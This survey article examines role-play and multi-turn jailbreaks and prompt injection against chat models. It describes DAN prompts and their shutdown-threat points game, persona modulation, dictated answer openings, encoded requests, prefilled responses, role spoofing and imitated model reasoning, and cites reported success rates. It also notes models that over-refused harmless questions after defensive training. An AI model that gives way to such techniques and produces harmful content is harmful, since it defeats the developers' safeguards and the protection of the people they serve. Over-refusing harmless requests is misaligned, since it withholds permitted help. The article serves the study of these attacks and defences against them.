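# Multi-turn priming and role-play attacks on frontier language models: how they developed and how well they work

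## Direct prompt injection and how chat models learn to refuse

In direct prompt injection, a user types input that makes an AI language model act against the instructions of its developer or of the business that operates it. If the input targets the model's safety rules, such as a rule against helping to build weapons, it is called a jailbreak. The models discussed here are the ones behind chat products like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Most attacks on them need no programming, only ordinary sentences that anyone with access to the chat window can type.

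Some of these attacks use role-play, in which the user gives the model a fictional character or scene and puts the request inside it, as in the "Do Anything Now" prompts. Others use multi-turn priming, in which earlier messages in a conversation make the model more likely to answer a later request. In others, the user draws on knowledge of how developers train models to word a request so that one trained habit works against another. No current system is immune to misuse of this sort, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025).

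The amount of harm that prompt injection causes is harder to establish. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that ranks software risks, put it at the top of its August 2026 list for language-model applications, as it had in both earlier editions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reported that it would have missed the top ten if the ranking had relied on recorded incidents alone. OWASP says this is because security teams work hard to stop injection, so few clear-cut cases reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if serious harm were rare.

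### One stream of text

A large language model takes a text and calculates how likely each possible next token is, where a token is a word or part of one. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. In a chat, the software joins the whole conversation into a single text before the model produces each answer. This text begins with the system prompt, which contains instructions from the developer or operator that the user normally cannot see. It might tell the model that it works for a bank and should stick to questions about accounts. The user's messages and the model's answers follow in order, and short markers between the parts label each one as system, user or assistant.

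The model's only information about a conversation is its text. When the user sends a tenth message, the model processes the previous nine again together with its own nine answers, and those answers influence the next one just as the rest of the text does. Multi-turn priming depends on this influence, because a sixth answer that went a little too far is still a precedent for the tenth.

Developers intend the markers to show which text takes priority. The model should follow the system prompt over the user, and it should use a fetched web page as information without following any instructions in it. But the markers are only tokens in the same stream as the rest of the text. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to the lack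 of separate channels for data and instructions.

Engineers faced the same problem in the telephone network, which once carried voices and control signals on the same line, so a caller could whistle commands to it. A standard introduced in the 1980s fixed this by moving the control signals to a separate channel, according to Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024). Websites had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by fixing the command in advance, so the database engine cannot treat the contents of the field as an instruction.

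In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warned security staff not to expect the kind of fix for language models that works against SQL injection. A database engine handles commands and stored values differently by design, so engineers have a boundary to enforce. A language model only predicts the next token. Training it to give priority to instructions, or marking some of the text as data, adds a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't have. David C concludes that developers can reduce the risk but may never remove it, and should limit what a model can do if an attack succeeds.

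*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested how much the markers matter in practice by examining models' internal activity. The researchers wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different role markers and trained simple classifiers to identify the marker from that activity. Since the words were the same in every copy, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the marker. The researchers then applied them to a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. With the correct markers, the classifiers gave the reasoning passages an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. That average was 83% with no markers and 85% when the researchers labelled the whole conversation as user text. In that last case, the probability for "user" was 2%.

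So the wording determined the result, and the label had little effect. This was one conversation in one fairly small model, but tests on other models pointed the same way. The measure also predicted behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to use planted text to make an agent (a model that can use tools) leak data, the attack worked in 2% of the cases with the least confusion about roles and in 70% of those with the most. Whoever writes the text can choose its style, even though the developer controls the markers.

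### Instruction tuning and refusal training

If the structure of the input does not provide the barrier, training has to. Developers first pre-train a model to predict enormous quantities of text, much of it from the internet. The resulting model has wide knowledge but no particular tendency to help. Given a question, it may continue with five more, because lists of questions are common on the web. It also has no tendency to refuse, and it has learned some material that its developer would prefer it not to pass on.

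Instruction tuning turns this text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. It usually has two steps, which Vassilev and colleagues illustrate with InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022. In supervised fine-tuning, people write example conversations with good answers, and the developer trains the model to predict those answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model produces several answers to the same request and people rank them. A second model learns to predict those rankings. The developer then adjusts the chat model to make answers with high predicted rankings more likely.

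Refusal training applies the same tools to harmful requests. Developers add examples in which the right answer to a request, such as one for a working explosive, is to decline, and they reward such refusals. They also include harmless requests that sound alarming, because otherwise the model starts to refuse chemistry students and crime novelists. In practice developers mix this material with the rest of the tuning, but conceptually the model first learns a general habit of doing what users ask, and then a set of exceptions to it.

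Both stages shift a very large number of numerical parameters a little at a time, until the model is likely to refuse when given text that resembles the training examples. Neither stage adds a rule that checks requests against a list of forbidden topics. The knowledge behind a refused answer generally stays in the model, which is why Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers as trying to "recover or re-enable" harmful capabilities.

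"Probable" has a literal meaning here, since the software usually picks each token partly at random. Suppose a model refuses a certain request 99% of the time, and a user sends it in 100 separate conversations. The chance of at least one answer is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A real attacker would more likely change the wording, and the 99% applies only to the original text. Adding a fictional frame or a long friendly preamble may raise or lower the probability of a refusal, and the only way to find out is to test the new version.

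Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a model might resist prompt injection. It might recognize that a command comes from a source without authority, which would also protect it against new attacks. Or it might only recognize that the command resembles attacks from its training, in which case the protection fails once an attack looks unfamiliar. They think current defences mostly rely on resemblance, and cite models with near-perfect benchmark scores that human testers still break almost every time. Always identifying the speaker correctly would help less against jailbreaks, because the user is entitled to make requests and the model must still decide which are acceptable. Developers have therefore added safety classifiers, separate models that screen inputs or outputs and can block them.

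### Is a jailbreak a kind of prompt injection?

In a direct injection, the attacker is the user. An attacker using indirect injection hides instructions in a web page, email or document that someone else's model will later process, so the user is usually the victim, or at least an unwitting carrier. In David C's example, a job applicant puts invisible text in a CV telling the recruiter's screening model to approve the application.

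Security writers mostly agree on that division, but they disagree about where jailbreaks belong, and some have changed their minds. The first edition of OWASP's list, in 2023, described direct injections as "also known as 'jailbreaking'" in *LLM01*, its entry on prompt injection, and defined them as attacks that overwrite or reveal the system prompt. Schulhoff (2024) had long regarded jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection but, as *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking* recounts, was persuaded by an exchange on X that the two terms name separate problems.

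A month later, in March 2024, Simon Willison (2024), the software developer who named prompt injection, complained that people kept using the term to mean jailbreaking. In his definitions, as quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, prompt injection is an attack on an application that works by joining untrusted input to the developer's trusted prompt, while jailbreaking is an attack on the safety filters built into the model. An attack therefore counts as prompt injection only if it involves joining trusted and untrusted text, which preserves the analogy with SQL injection that gave the attack its name.

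OWASP (2024), by contrast, stopped equating jailbreaking with prompt injection in its November 2024 edition. It classed jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection, in which the input causes the model to disregard its safety protocols entirely. According to Respan (2026), a company that sells security testing, the August 2026 edition keeps that classification and defines a jailbreak as a direct injection meant to make the model violate its safety protocols.

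The NIST taxonomy of 2025 falls between these positions. Vassilev and colleagues define a direct prompting attack as any attack by the system's main user through ordinary access. It counts as direct prompt injection when the user's instructions are combined with higher-trust ones, such as a system prompt, and as a jailbreak when it aims to get around restrictions on the model's output. Direct prompt injection and jailbreaking therefore overlap, but neither contains the other. The document does not always follow these definitions, since its index lists every direct prompting attack under "Prompt Injection".

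Most real cases are classified in much the same way under each scheme. A customer who gets a shop's support bot to reveal its system prompt has carried out a prompt injection by all of these definitions, though in 2023 OWASP would also have called it a jailbreak. The schemes differ on a user who talks a model with no system prompt into giving dangerous instructions. Willison and NIST call that a jailbreak but not an injection, while OWASP has counted it as both since 2024. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as an injection only if it imitates a source with more authority than the user has.

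The disagreement over definitions is partly about who has to fix the vulnerability. An application developer can rewrite a system prompt, filter inputs and restrict what the model may do, but cannot retrain another company's model. OWASP uses the wider definition but acknowledges this limit, noting that preventing jailbreaks requires continual updates to the model's training and safety mechanisms. The wider definition is still more useful for conversational attacks, because an attacker can use the same invented character against the application developer's instructions in one message and the model developer's safety rules in the next.

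### Counting successes

Tests of these attacks nearly always report an attack success rate, which is the share of either attempts or harmful goals that the test counts as successes. The two shares can differ widely. Suppose a test makes five attempts at each of 100 harmful goals, and 60 of the 500 attempts succeed. The rate per attempt is 12%. If the 60 successes are spread across 30 goals, the rate per goal is 30%, because a goal counts as a success when at least one attempt at it works.

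The success rate per attempt does not determine the success rate per goal. If 100 goals are tried five times each and 60 attempts succeed, the successes could come from 12 goals where every attempt worked, for a rate of 12% per goal, or from 60 goals where one attempt worked, for a rate of 60%. The rate per attempt suits an operator who wants to know what share of hostile messages gets through. An attacker with time to spare cares about the rate per goal. That rate can only stay level or rise with more tries, so it means little unless the number of tries is also reported.

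Both figures also depend on the judge, the person or model that decides whether an answer counts as a success for the attacker. A lenient judge may count any answer that is not a refusal. A strict judge counts only answers that would help somebody do harm, and rejects those that are vague or wrong. If a strict judge rejects 24 of the 60 successes in the example, the rate per attempt drops to 7.2%.

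The choice of attack can matter more than either. Ye and colleagues tested six OpenAI models on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests. The bare requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded between 0% and 4% of the time, while the researchers' own new attack succeeded at rates from 17% to more than 80%. They took the figures for the standard jailbreaks from OpenAI's model cards, the documents that accompany a release, so some of the gap may come from differences in testing, but it is too wide for that to be the main explanation.

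## Invented characters: the first widely shared attacks, 2022 and 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and within days users found that they could use fiction to get past its refusals. On 4 December, Willison described a game in which the player first gets ChatGPT to lecture them about obeying the law, then tries to persuade it to list ideas for crimes. One of his tips was to claim to be writing a novel with evil characters.

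A cover story like this has to fit the question, so the user needs a new one for each topic. But a user can keep the same character for a whole conversation, and other people can copy it. Know Your Meme dates the best-known example to 15 December 2022, when a member of Reddit's ChatGPT forum posted a prompt asking the chatbot to play DAN ("Do Anything Now"), an AI with no rules. The prompt's author was a 22-year-old student who gave only his first name, Walker. According to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT’s evil twin, DAN* (2023), he got the idea from users who were making ChatGPT imitate a computer terminal or a spiteful teenager.

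As DAN, ChatGPT named a culprit for the Kennedy assassination and gave the exact minute at which AI would escape human control. Some answers were much nastier, and a lot of the output was plainly made up. For *Breaking ChatGPT*, Getahun (2023) interviewed Walker and the makers of several later versions. Walker had spent about an hour and a half testing his prompt. The interviewees generally agreed that OpenAI should have some filters but thought it had made them too strict. They were also enjoying themselves, and one wanted to see how popular their post would be compared with other DAN posts.

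### How the prompts grew

Within days of Walker's post, some users found that the prompt had stopped working. ChatGPT would refuse questions even while playing DAN, and reminders to stay in character didn't help. Other users changed the wording until it worked again and posted the results as DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on. They suspected OpenAI of blocking each version, but the company declined to comment on DAN to either The Washington Post or Vice. OpenAI's general method of defending against attacks is better documented. Willison (2023) recorded in March that the company used one chatbot to write attacks on another and added the successful ones to ChatGPT's training data, hoping ChatGPT would learn to ignore them.

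The first DAN prompt had only a short backstory, about an AI that had got free of its rules. By February 2023, DAN 5.0 had added a game in which ChatGPT started with 35 points and lost some every time it refused. The prompt warned that ChatGPT would cease to exist at zero. Users could not carry out this threat, but many reported that it brought ChatGPT back into character. It did not always work, according to CNBC's *ChatGPT’s ‘jailbreak’ tries to make the A.I. break its own rules*. The Washington Post attributed the threat's effect to next-word prediction, since a frightened and obedient reply is a plausible continuation of a death threat.

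Other characters followed, and Alex Albert, a computer science student, collected them on a website called Jailbreak Chat, where visitors voted on how well each one worked. Metz (2023), in *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts*, reported that one of them, an evil confidant, could get the original ChatGPT model to explain how to pick a lock. The prompt worked only occasionally on GPT-4, the stronger model OpenAI released in March 2023. Another prompt on the site cast the model as a translator rather than a villain. An OpenAI spokesperson told Metz that the company encouraged people to push the limits of its models and learned from what they did, but might suspend or ban users who kept breaking its policies.

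These additions made the role-play scaffold, the fictional frame around a request, more elaborate. In layered role-play, one fiction contains another. Some prompts from 2023 gave the model two voices, a normal one and one that always opposed it. Others set up an imaginary world first and put the rest of the attack inside it. If most refusal training examples are direct requests, layers might help because each one makes the text look less like those examples and more like a story, which a model would normally continue. This is hard to confirm from the prompts people shared, because they also differed in many other ways.

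### A year of shared prompts

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was the first large study of the prompts that people were sharing. The first version, published in August 2023, covered 6,387 prompts from a six-month period. The revised version covers 15,140 prompts from December 2022 to December 2023, gathered from 14 sources: Reddit forums, Discord servers, prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. The researchers counted 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, mostly by relying on users' tags. Three people then labelled a random sample of 400 prompts and agreed with one another almost perfectly.

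Most people who shared jailbreaks were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that shared one, 79% did so only once, while 28 continued sharing them for more than 100 days. The researchers counted the character edits needed to turn each prompt into each of the others, linked those that were similar enough, and used an algorithm to find clusters. This produced 131 groups. About nine in ten contained fewer than nine prompts and lasted 42 days on average. The 11 larger groups lasted 208 days on average and spread across more sites.

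The DAN family was the earliest and most widespread of these groups, with prompts averaging 426 tokens. A later group that combined several tactics averaged 934. Jailbreaks in general got longer over the year, and their average length peaked in the three months when OpenAI released updated models. Longer prompts were not clearly more successful, since the correlation between length and success was weak (0.156) and could easily have been due to chance.

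The main test used five prompts from each of the 11 large groups and 30 questions on each of 13 topics that OpenAI's usage policy restricted. The researchers asked every question five times with every prompt, for a total of 107,250 attempts. An attempt counted as a success only if the response answered the question, so a general description of a botnet did not count as instructions for building one. The success rates are per attempt.

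| Model | No jailbreak | Average of 55 jailbreaks | Most effective jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 | 44.2% | 68.5% | 99.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 52.8% | 55.5% | 91.0% |
| ChatGLM | 59.7% | 68.1% | 97.3% |
| Dolly | 85.7% | 87.0% | 93.9% |
| Vicuna | 47.7% | 65.6% | 95.0% |

The first column is high because the topics included political lobbying and legal and financial advice, which most of the models readily helped with. GPT-3.5 answered 97% of the lobbying questions with no jailbreak and only 90% with one, because some of the characters were too narrow for the task. The questions about illegal activity are more informative. GPT-3.5 answered 5% of them with no jailbreak, 52% with the average jailbreak, and 100% with the best one. The last column overstates an attacker's success because the best jailbreak was chosen after the test, but users of a site with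 a voting system could select jailbreaks in a similar way.

Five of the prompts worked more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of them had been online for over 240 days. The researchers tested it on fixed versions of the models from March 2023, so their results don't show whether it worked on the live product throughout that time.

They also compared three versions of GPT-3.5. The average success rate was 68.5% on the March version, 67.1% on the June version and 10.3% on the November version. The rate for questions with no jailbreak stayed at about 41% over the same period, so OpenAI had not made the model stricter about the topics. The November model would not even answer what one plus one is when one of the failed prompts was attached, so it was apparently reacting to the prompt and ignoring the question. Rewording the prompts raised the average to between 27%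 and 39%, depending on the method, and the best rate from 48% to as much as 86%. This fits Ye and colleagues' later suspicion that defences mostly rely on resemblance to known attacks.

### Automating the character

Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, estimated that writing a successful character by hand took one to four hours, so they used GPT-4 instead. For each of 43 categories of harm, GPT-4 wrote a request, five characters who would probably go along with it, and three prompts to bring out each character. The researchers sampled three answers per prompt, or 45 per category from each model they attacked. The process cost less than $3 and took less than ten minutes per category.

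The share of harmful answers rose from 0.23% to 42.48% on GPT-4, from 1.40% to 61.03% on Anthropic's Claude 2, and from 0.23% to 35.92% on Vicuna-33B, an open model. GPT-4 also judged which answers were harmful. Compared with the researchers' own labels for 300 answers, it missed about a third of the harmful ones and seldom flagged a harmless one, so the true rates were probably higher.

But many of the answers were harmful only in a weak sense. Some of the requests sounded innocent, such as one about the roles of men and women in society, which a model would answer harmlessly unless it was playing a bigot. The near-zero baseline therefore doesn't mean that the characters overcame hundreds of refusals. The attack did best on xenophobia (96% across the three models), disinformation campaigns (83%) and sexism (81%), which require the character's attitude but no dangerous knowledge. Shah and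 colleagues also obtained instructions for making drugs and a bomb, but only after a person spent 10 to 30 minutes adjusting the automated prompts and talking to the model.

On GPT-4 and Vicuna, the researchers put the character in the system prompt, which users of an ordinary chat window do not control. Claude 2, which had the highest rate, had no system prompt at the time, so they put the character in the user's message.

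### Why fiction is hard to police

A developer could block these attacks by training a model to refuse every role, but people also use role-play for games and stories, and their requests look much like the attacks. When Shen and colleagues mapped their prompts by meaning, most of the jailbreaks landed next to harmless prompts that asked ChatGPT to play a character in a game or story, so a filter based on meaning alone would have trouble separating them.

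*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) treats the helpful assistant as a role too, which makes the problem look deeper. In this account, the developer opens the text with a description of a friendly, knowledgeable assistant, and the model continues as such a character plausibly would. The conversation then adds to that description and can overwrite it. The argument is mainly about models that have not had refusal training, since that training makes the assistant role harder to dislodge. Still, a good assistant needs to be able to take on a character from a description, and DAN relied on that same ability. Researchers soon described the conflict between following instructions and refusing as one of competing objectives.

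A filter also cannot judge an answer by whether it is fiction. A character in a thriller can pick a lock without the reader learning how, but if he names each tool and explains each step, the reader can use the instructions without the story. The evil confidant's answer that Metz reported gave such instructions, as an ordinary explanation of lockpicking in a pantomime villain's voice. The harm in hateful speech depends more on context. A villain's rant may belong in a novel but become propaganda once somebody posts it on its own. The model has only the conversation to go on, and a user who claims to be writing a novel may be lying.

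The separate filters available in 2023 helped little. In Shen and colleagues' tests on GPT-3.5, OpenAI's moderation tool reduced the average success rate by 9.1 percentage points, and two other filters reduced it by 3.0 and 1.9 points. However, fiction also makes the answers less reliable. Some DAN prompts required the model to invent an answer if it didn't have one, and a user without expertise would struggle to tell an invented procedure from a real one.

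### Does the model believe it is the character?

A jailbreak such as DAN shows that the model can produce disagreeable characters, which is unsurprising after training on so much human writing. Shanahan and colleagues see no true voice underneath. They reject the common explanations that the model comes to believe it is the character, or that the character was there all along behind the polite assistant. Walker himself suggested the second explanation when he told The Washington Post that he had wanted to invite ChatGPT to be its real self.

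They compare the model's role-play to a game of twenty questions. A model asked to think of an object will answer each question consistently with its earlier answers, and if the player gives up, it will name an object that fits them. But if the player regenerates that last answer, the model may name a different object that fits equally well, because it never settled on one. In the same way, the model can write the next line that DAN would plausibly say without having settled on being DAN.

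In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), Sturgeon, Africa and Black tested more directly whether a model believes what it says in character. They had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, play ten historical figures and five general types of people from the past. For each character, they wrote false statements that the person would have believed and others on the same topics that the person would have rejected. One statement of the first kind was the idea, held by Darwin's contemporaries, that light travels through an ether. They then used a probe, a classifier like the one Ye and colleagues trained, to estimate whether the model represented each statement as true.

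When a system prompt told it whom to play, the model answered every question about its identity in character. The character's false beliefs scored slightly higher on the probe than the comparison statements but stayed close to the other falsehoods. Further training on 300 examples of the character's speech moved their scores by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. When asked whether they were sure, the trained models stood by 14% of the character's false beliefs, compared with 65% of the true statements the character would have accepted. They often withdrew the claim while still talking like Darwin. A much more intensive form of character training, which nobody can carry out from a chat window, raised the 14% to 62%.

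The probe may be measuring how plausible a statement sounds, as Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge. Believing in the ether is also rather different from believing that one has no rules. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), which is more directly about jailbreaks, found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the tendency to refuse it, and that certain jailbreaks weaken the tendency to refuse without removing the representation of harm. In those cases, at least, the model answers a request that it still represents as harmful. Together these results are evidence against the idea that a prompt has to change the model's beliefs, although some attacks may do so.

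### What has changed since

Old DAN prompts are now unlikely to work on current chatbots. GAO, the US congressional watchdog, wrote in December 2025 that developers had programmed their systems to stop them, but that role-play could still work, especially when combined with other techniques. Developers have since looked for ways to keep the assistant's own character stable, as well as to recognize known attacks.

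In *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used an automated search to evolve character descriptions that cut refusals by 50 to 70% across GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. On one set of 520 harmful requests, GPT-4o's refusals fell from 99.2% to 0.8%, but its harmful answers only rose from 3.7% to 4.4%, because the model mostly gave harmless answers instead of refusing. Adding the character description to other attacks made more difference. The strongest of those attacks succeeded against GPT-4o on 54.6% of the same requests by itself, and on 71.2% with the character description.

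## Attacks that use knowledge of how models are trained, 2023 and 2024

The people who shared DAN prompts mostly found what worked by trial and error. In 2023, some researchers instead tried to predict a model's weaknesses from how its developer had trained it. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why refusal training fails and used both to design new attacks.

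Wei and colleagues called one way that safety training fails "competing objectives". A chat model has learned to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. These objectives are usually compatible, but an attacker can word a request so that refusing conflicts with the rest of the training. One attack in the study told the model to begin its answer with words that a refusal rarely follows. Developers train models not to refuse harmless instructions like this one, so the model complies, and then goes on to answer the request because a refusal would be an unlikely continuation. Wei and colleagues thought DAN prompts worked similarly, through their many instructions about how to play the character.

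The other reason is mismatched generalization, which arises because pre-training covers far more kinds of text than refusal training does. A model may learn from the web to read text in an unusual encoding, while nearly all its refusal examples are ordinary requests in plain prose. If a harmful request arrives in a form that the model understands but refusal training didn't cover, the model may respond as if it had no refusal training.

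### Testing the explanation

Wei and colleagues tried 30 ways of presenting a request, including the plain request as a control and weakened versions of some attacks. They used 32 harmful requests, made up of all 16 examples in OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 16 adapted from Anthropic's safety testing. The companies had used such examples to improve their models, so it should have been hard to get the models to answer these requests. The researchers labelled each response by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear. They didn't check whether the answers were accurate, so the scoring was fairly lenient. The table shows the percentage of the 32 requests that each model answered.

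| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| Most effective role-play prompt from Jailbreak Chat | 97% | 75% | 9% |
| Request and answer in a text encoding | 3% | 34% | 38% |
| At least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Combinations of simple techniques worked best, succeeding on 94% of the 32 requests with GPT-4 and 84% with Claude. To check that the attacks were not just tuned to those requests, the researchers tried the strongest ones on 317 new requests that both models refused when asked plainly. The best combination got GPT-4 to answer 93% of them and Claude to answer 89%.

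The weakened versions test the theory better. When the researchers replaced the dictated opening with a neutral greeting, the attack's success on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6%, so the choice of words mattered, as competing objectives would predict. The evidence for mismatched generalization is less direct, because OpenAI and Anthropic did not publish their refusal examples and outsiders could not check what they lacked. The two explanations also overlap, because a long role-play prompt gives the model instructions to follow and also looks unlike the requests in refusal training. Either could explain a success. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the pair as a prominent hypothesis about failures that researchers did not understand well enough.

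### Why scale alone would not help

Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger would not be enough to solve this problem. For example, GPT-3.5 could not read the encoded requests, and 91% of its responses were unclear, while GPT-4 could read them and answered about a third. GPT-4 had gained this ability without learning to refuse such requests reliably, and each new ability might bring the same problem.

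Making a model larger does not remove competing objectives either, because the developer trains it towards goals that conflict. OpenAI's published method for InstructGPT teaches the model to behave better but penalises it for moving too far from its pre-trained version, and a larger model trained this way still has to trade one goal against the other. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a filter cannot flag an encoded message that it is unable to decode.

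This is an argument against relying on scale alone, but better training might still work. It is also based on few models. GPT-4 had much more safety training than GPT-3.5, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of size.

Training against one known type of attack had mixed results. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play, and three of the four prompts from Jailbreak Chat never worked on it. But Claude also refused a harmless question when the researchers put it inside those prompts. A later version of GPT-3.5 similarly refused to add one and one. Claude also remained vulnerable to attacks that didn't involve role-play.

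### Refusals a few words deep

Wei and colleagues could not tell from outside the models why dictating the first words of an answer had so much effect. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) studied two small open models, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma. Both are available with and without safety training, so the researchers could measure what the training had changed.

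Researchers gave the chat version of Llama 2 a set of 330 harmful requests, and it opened with one of two stock refusal phrases 96.1% of the time. They then placed a refusal phrase at the start of the pre-trained version's answers, which had no refusal training behind them. Harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. For Gemma, they fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. A pre-trained model already continues a refusal once it has started, because such text usually continues that way. Safety training could therefore get most of its effect just by making those opening words more likely.

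Qi and colleagues ran harmful answers through the chat and pre-trained versions of each model. At every token position they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v)), where p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the chat version and the pre-trained version give to a possible next token v. The sum is zero if the versions agree and grows as they differ. It was high over the first few tokens and much lower after that, which means that once a harmful answer was under way, the chat version continued it much as the pre-trained version would.

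A model like this can look very safe in an ordinary test. Suppose it starts to comply with a request once in 1,000 tries, but gives a harmful answer 90% of the time once it has started. A tester who only sends the request will get a harmful answer 0.09% of the time (0.001 × 0.9). An attacker who can make the model start its reply by complying will get one 90% of the time.

Qi and colleagues traced the weakness to the training methods. People who write example answers don't normally begin to explain a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores the model's own answers. Once the model starts its answer to every harmful request with a refusal, it hardly ever produces the later parts of a harmful answer, so training hardly ever corrects them.

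Anyone running an open model can write the start of its answer, and Anthropic's API also allowed this at the time. The chat version of Llama 2 produced harmful text 42.1% of the time when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when they supplied 40. Someone typing into a chat window can't do this, but can ask for a particular opening, as in Wei and colleagues' attack, or resend a request until the model happens to produce one.

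The researchers proposed training on cases that people don't write. They built 256 examples from harmful requests. Half the time, the model learned to refuse at once. Otherwise, the example contained up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer followed by an abrupt refusal, to teach the model to stop after a bad start. They mixed in ordinary instructions to keep the model useful.

| Attack on Llama 2 (chat version) | Before | After |
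|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Computer-optimised text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Changed settings for picking tokens | 54.9% | 11.3% |

Retraining only slightly reduced how often judges preferred Llama to an older OpenAI model in a standard comparison, from 51.8% to 49.5%. But the optimised text still worked on nearly a fifth of requests, so shallow refusals were probably not the only weakness. The change also did not protect the model against someone who deliberately retrained it on harmful examples.

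Later work suggests that the shallowness comes from training and is not a limit on what models can represent. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signs of harm get stronger as a harmful answer gets longer, though they show up clearly only when researchers insert the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn. These signs can be used to restore the refusal. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) introduced training examples in stages. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer, this suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard training, on average across three models.

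### Imitating authority

Other attacks exploit the way models identify who is speaking. The user writes text that resembles a system instruction, a policy document or an earlier assistant turn in which the model seems to have already agreed to help. *ChatBug* (Jiang and colleagues, 2024) argued that models learn to rely on a chat format that users don't have to follow.

Wei and colleagues found that the evil confidant prompt from Jailbreak Chat never worked on GPT-4 when they sent it as a user message. When they made it the system prompt, GPT-4 answered 53% of the harmful requests. A chat user normally cannot edit the system prompt, but may be able to make a message look as if it came from there.

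Users of modern chat software cannot type the real markers between messages, because the software converts any imitation into ordinary text. A model could therefore always identify the speaker by using only the real markers. But Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that models also rely on wording and on text that resembles a message boundary. All these cues agree in normal training data, so models don't need to learn which ones are reliable.

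The researchers tested instructions planted in the results of a tool, such as an email the model had fetched. In a simple set of office and household tasks, planted text made to look like a user's message worked more than 95% of the time on every model tested, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where it worked 72.5% of the time. The tasks were harmless, so the results measure whether models mistake planted text for a user's message, not whether they would do harm. Chat users also gain nothing from this imitation because they are already the user, so they have to imitate a source with more authority. Still, the results show that recent models can misjudge who is speaking. In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained a model to resist imitations of wording, but it remained vulnerable to imitations of structure.

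Ye and colleagues tested a new attack, more relevant to chat users, that imitated the model's own reasoning. On the StrongREJECT requests, absurd arguments worked about as well as plausible ones (60% and 63% success). When the researchers kept the argument but removed the characteristic style of the model's reasoning, success fell from 61% to 10%, so the attack apparently depended on the style rather than on how persuasive the argument was.

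According to SecurityWeek, the security company HiddenLayer claimed in April 2025 that prompts resembling policy files could get any leading model to produce harmful content. HiddenLayer sells protection for AI systems, so it benefits when people take such threats seriously, but its claim fits the other evidence.

### OpenAI's instruction hierarchy

OpenAI's reply, in April 2024, was to train models to rank the sources of their instructions. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, compared existing models to a computer that runs every program with full administrator rights. In their ranking the developer's system prompt came first, then the user, then web pages and other tool results. (OpenAI has since separated its own system-level instructions from those of outside developers. OpenAI's *instruction hierarchy challenge* gives the current order as system, developer,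 user, tool.)

The model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is compatible with the ones above it. If a developer sets up a car-sales assistant and a customer asks for answers in Spanish, the model should switch to Spanish. If the customer tells it to sell a car for a dollar, it should ignore the instruction, or refuse if it has no other way to proceed.

To create training examples with compatible instructions, the researchers had a model write compound requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split them into parts. They placed the parts at different levels and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to respond as if the whole request had come from the developer. For conflicting instructions, they generated a developer's rule, such as a ban on legal advice, and a user message that tried to get round it. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer as if it had not seen that message,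 or to refuse if that left nothing to answer.

The new model was much more robust than a version that had the same general training but none of these examples. The largest improvement, 63%, was in resisting attempts to extract the system prompt. Wallace and colleagues say they left jailbreaks out of the training to see whether the benefit would extend to them, and resistance to jailbreaks improved by more than 30%.

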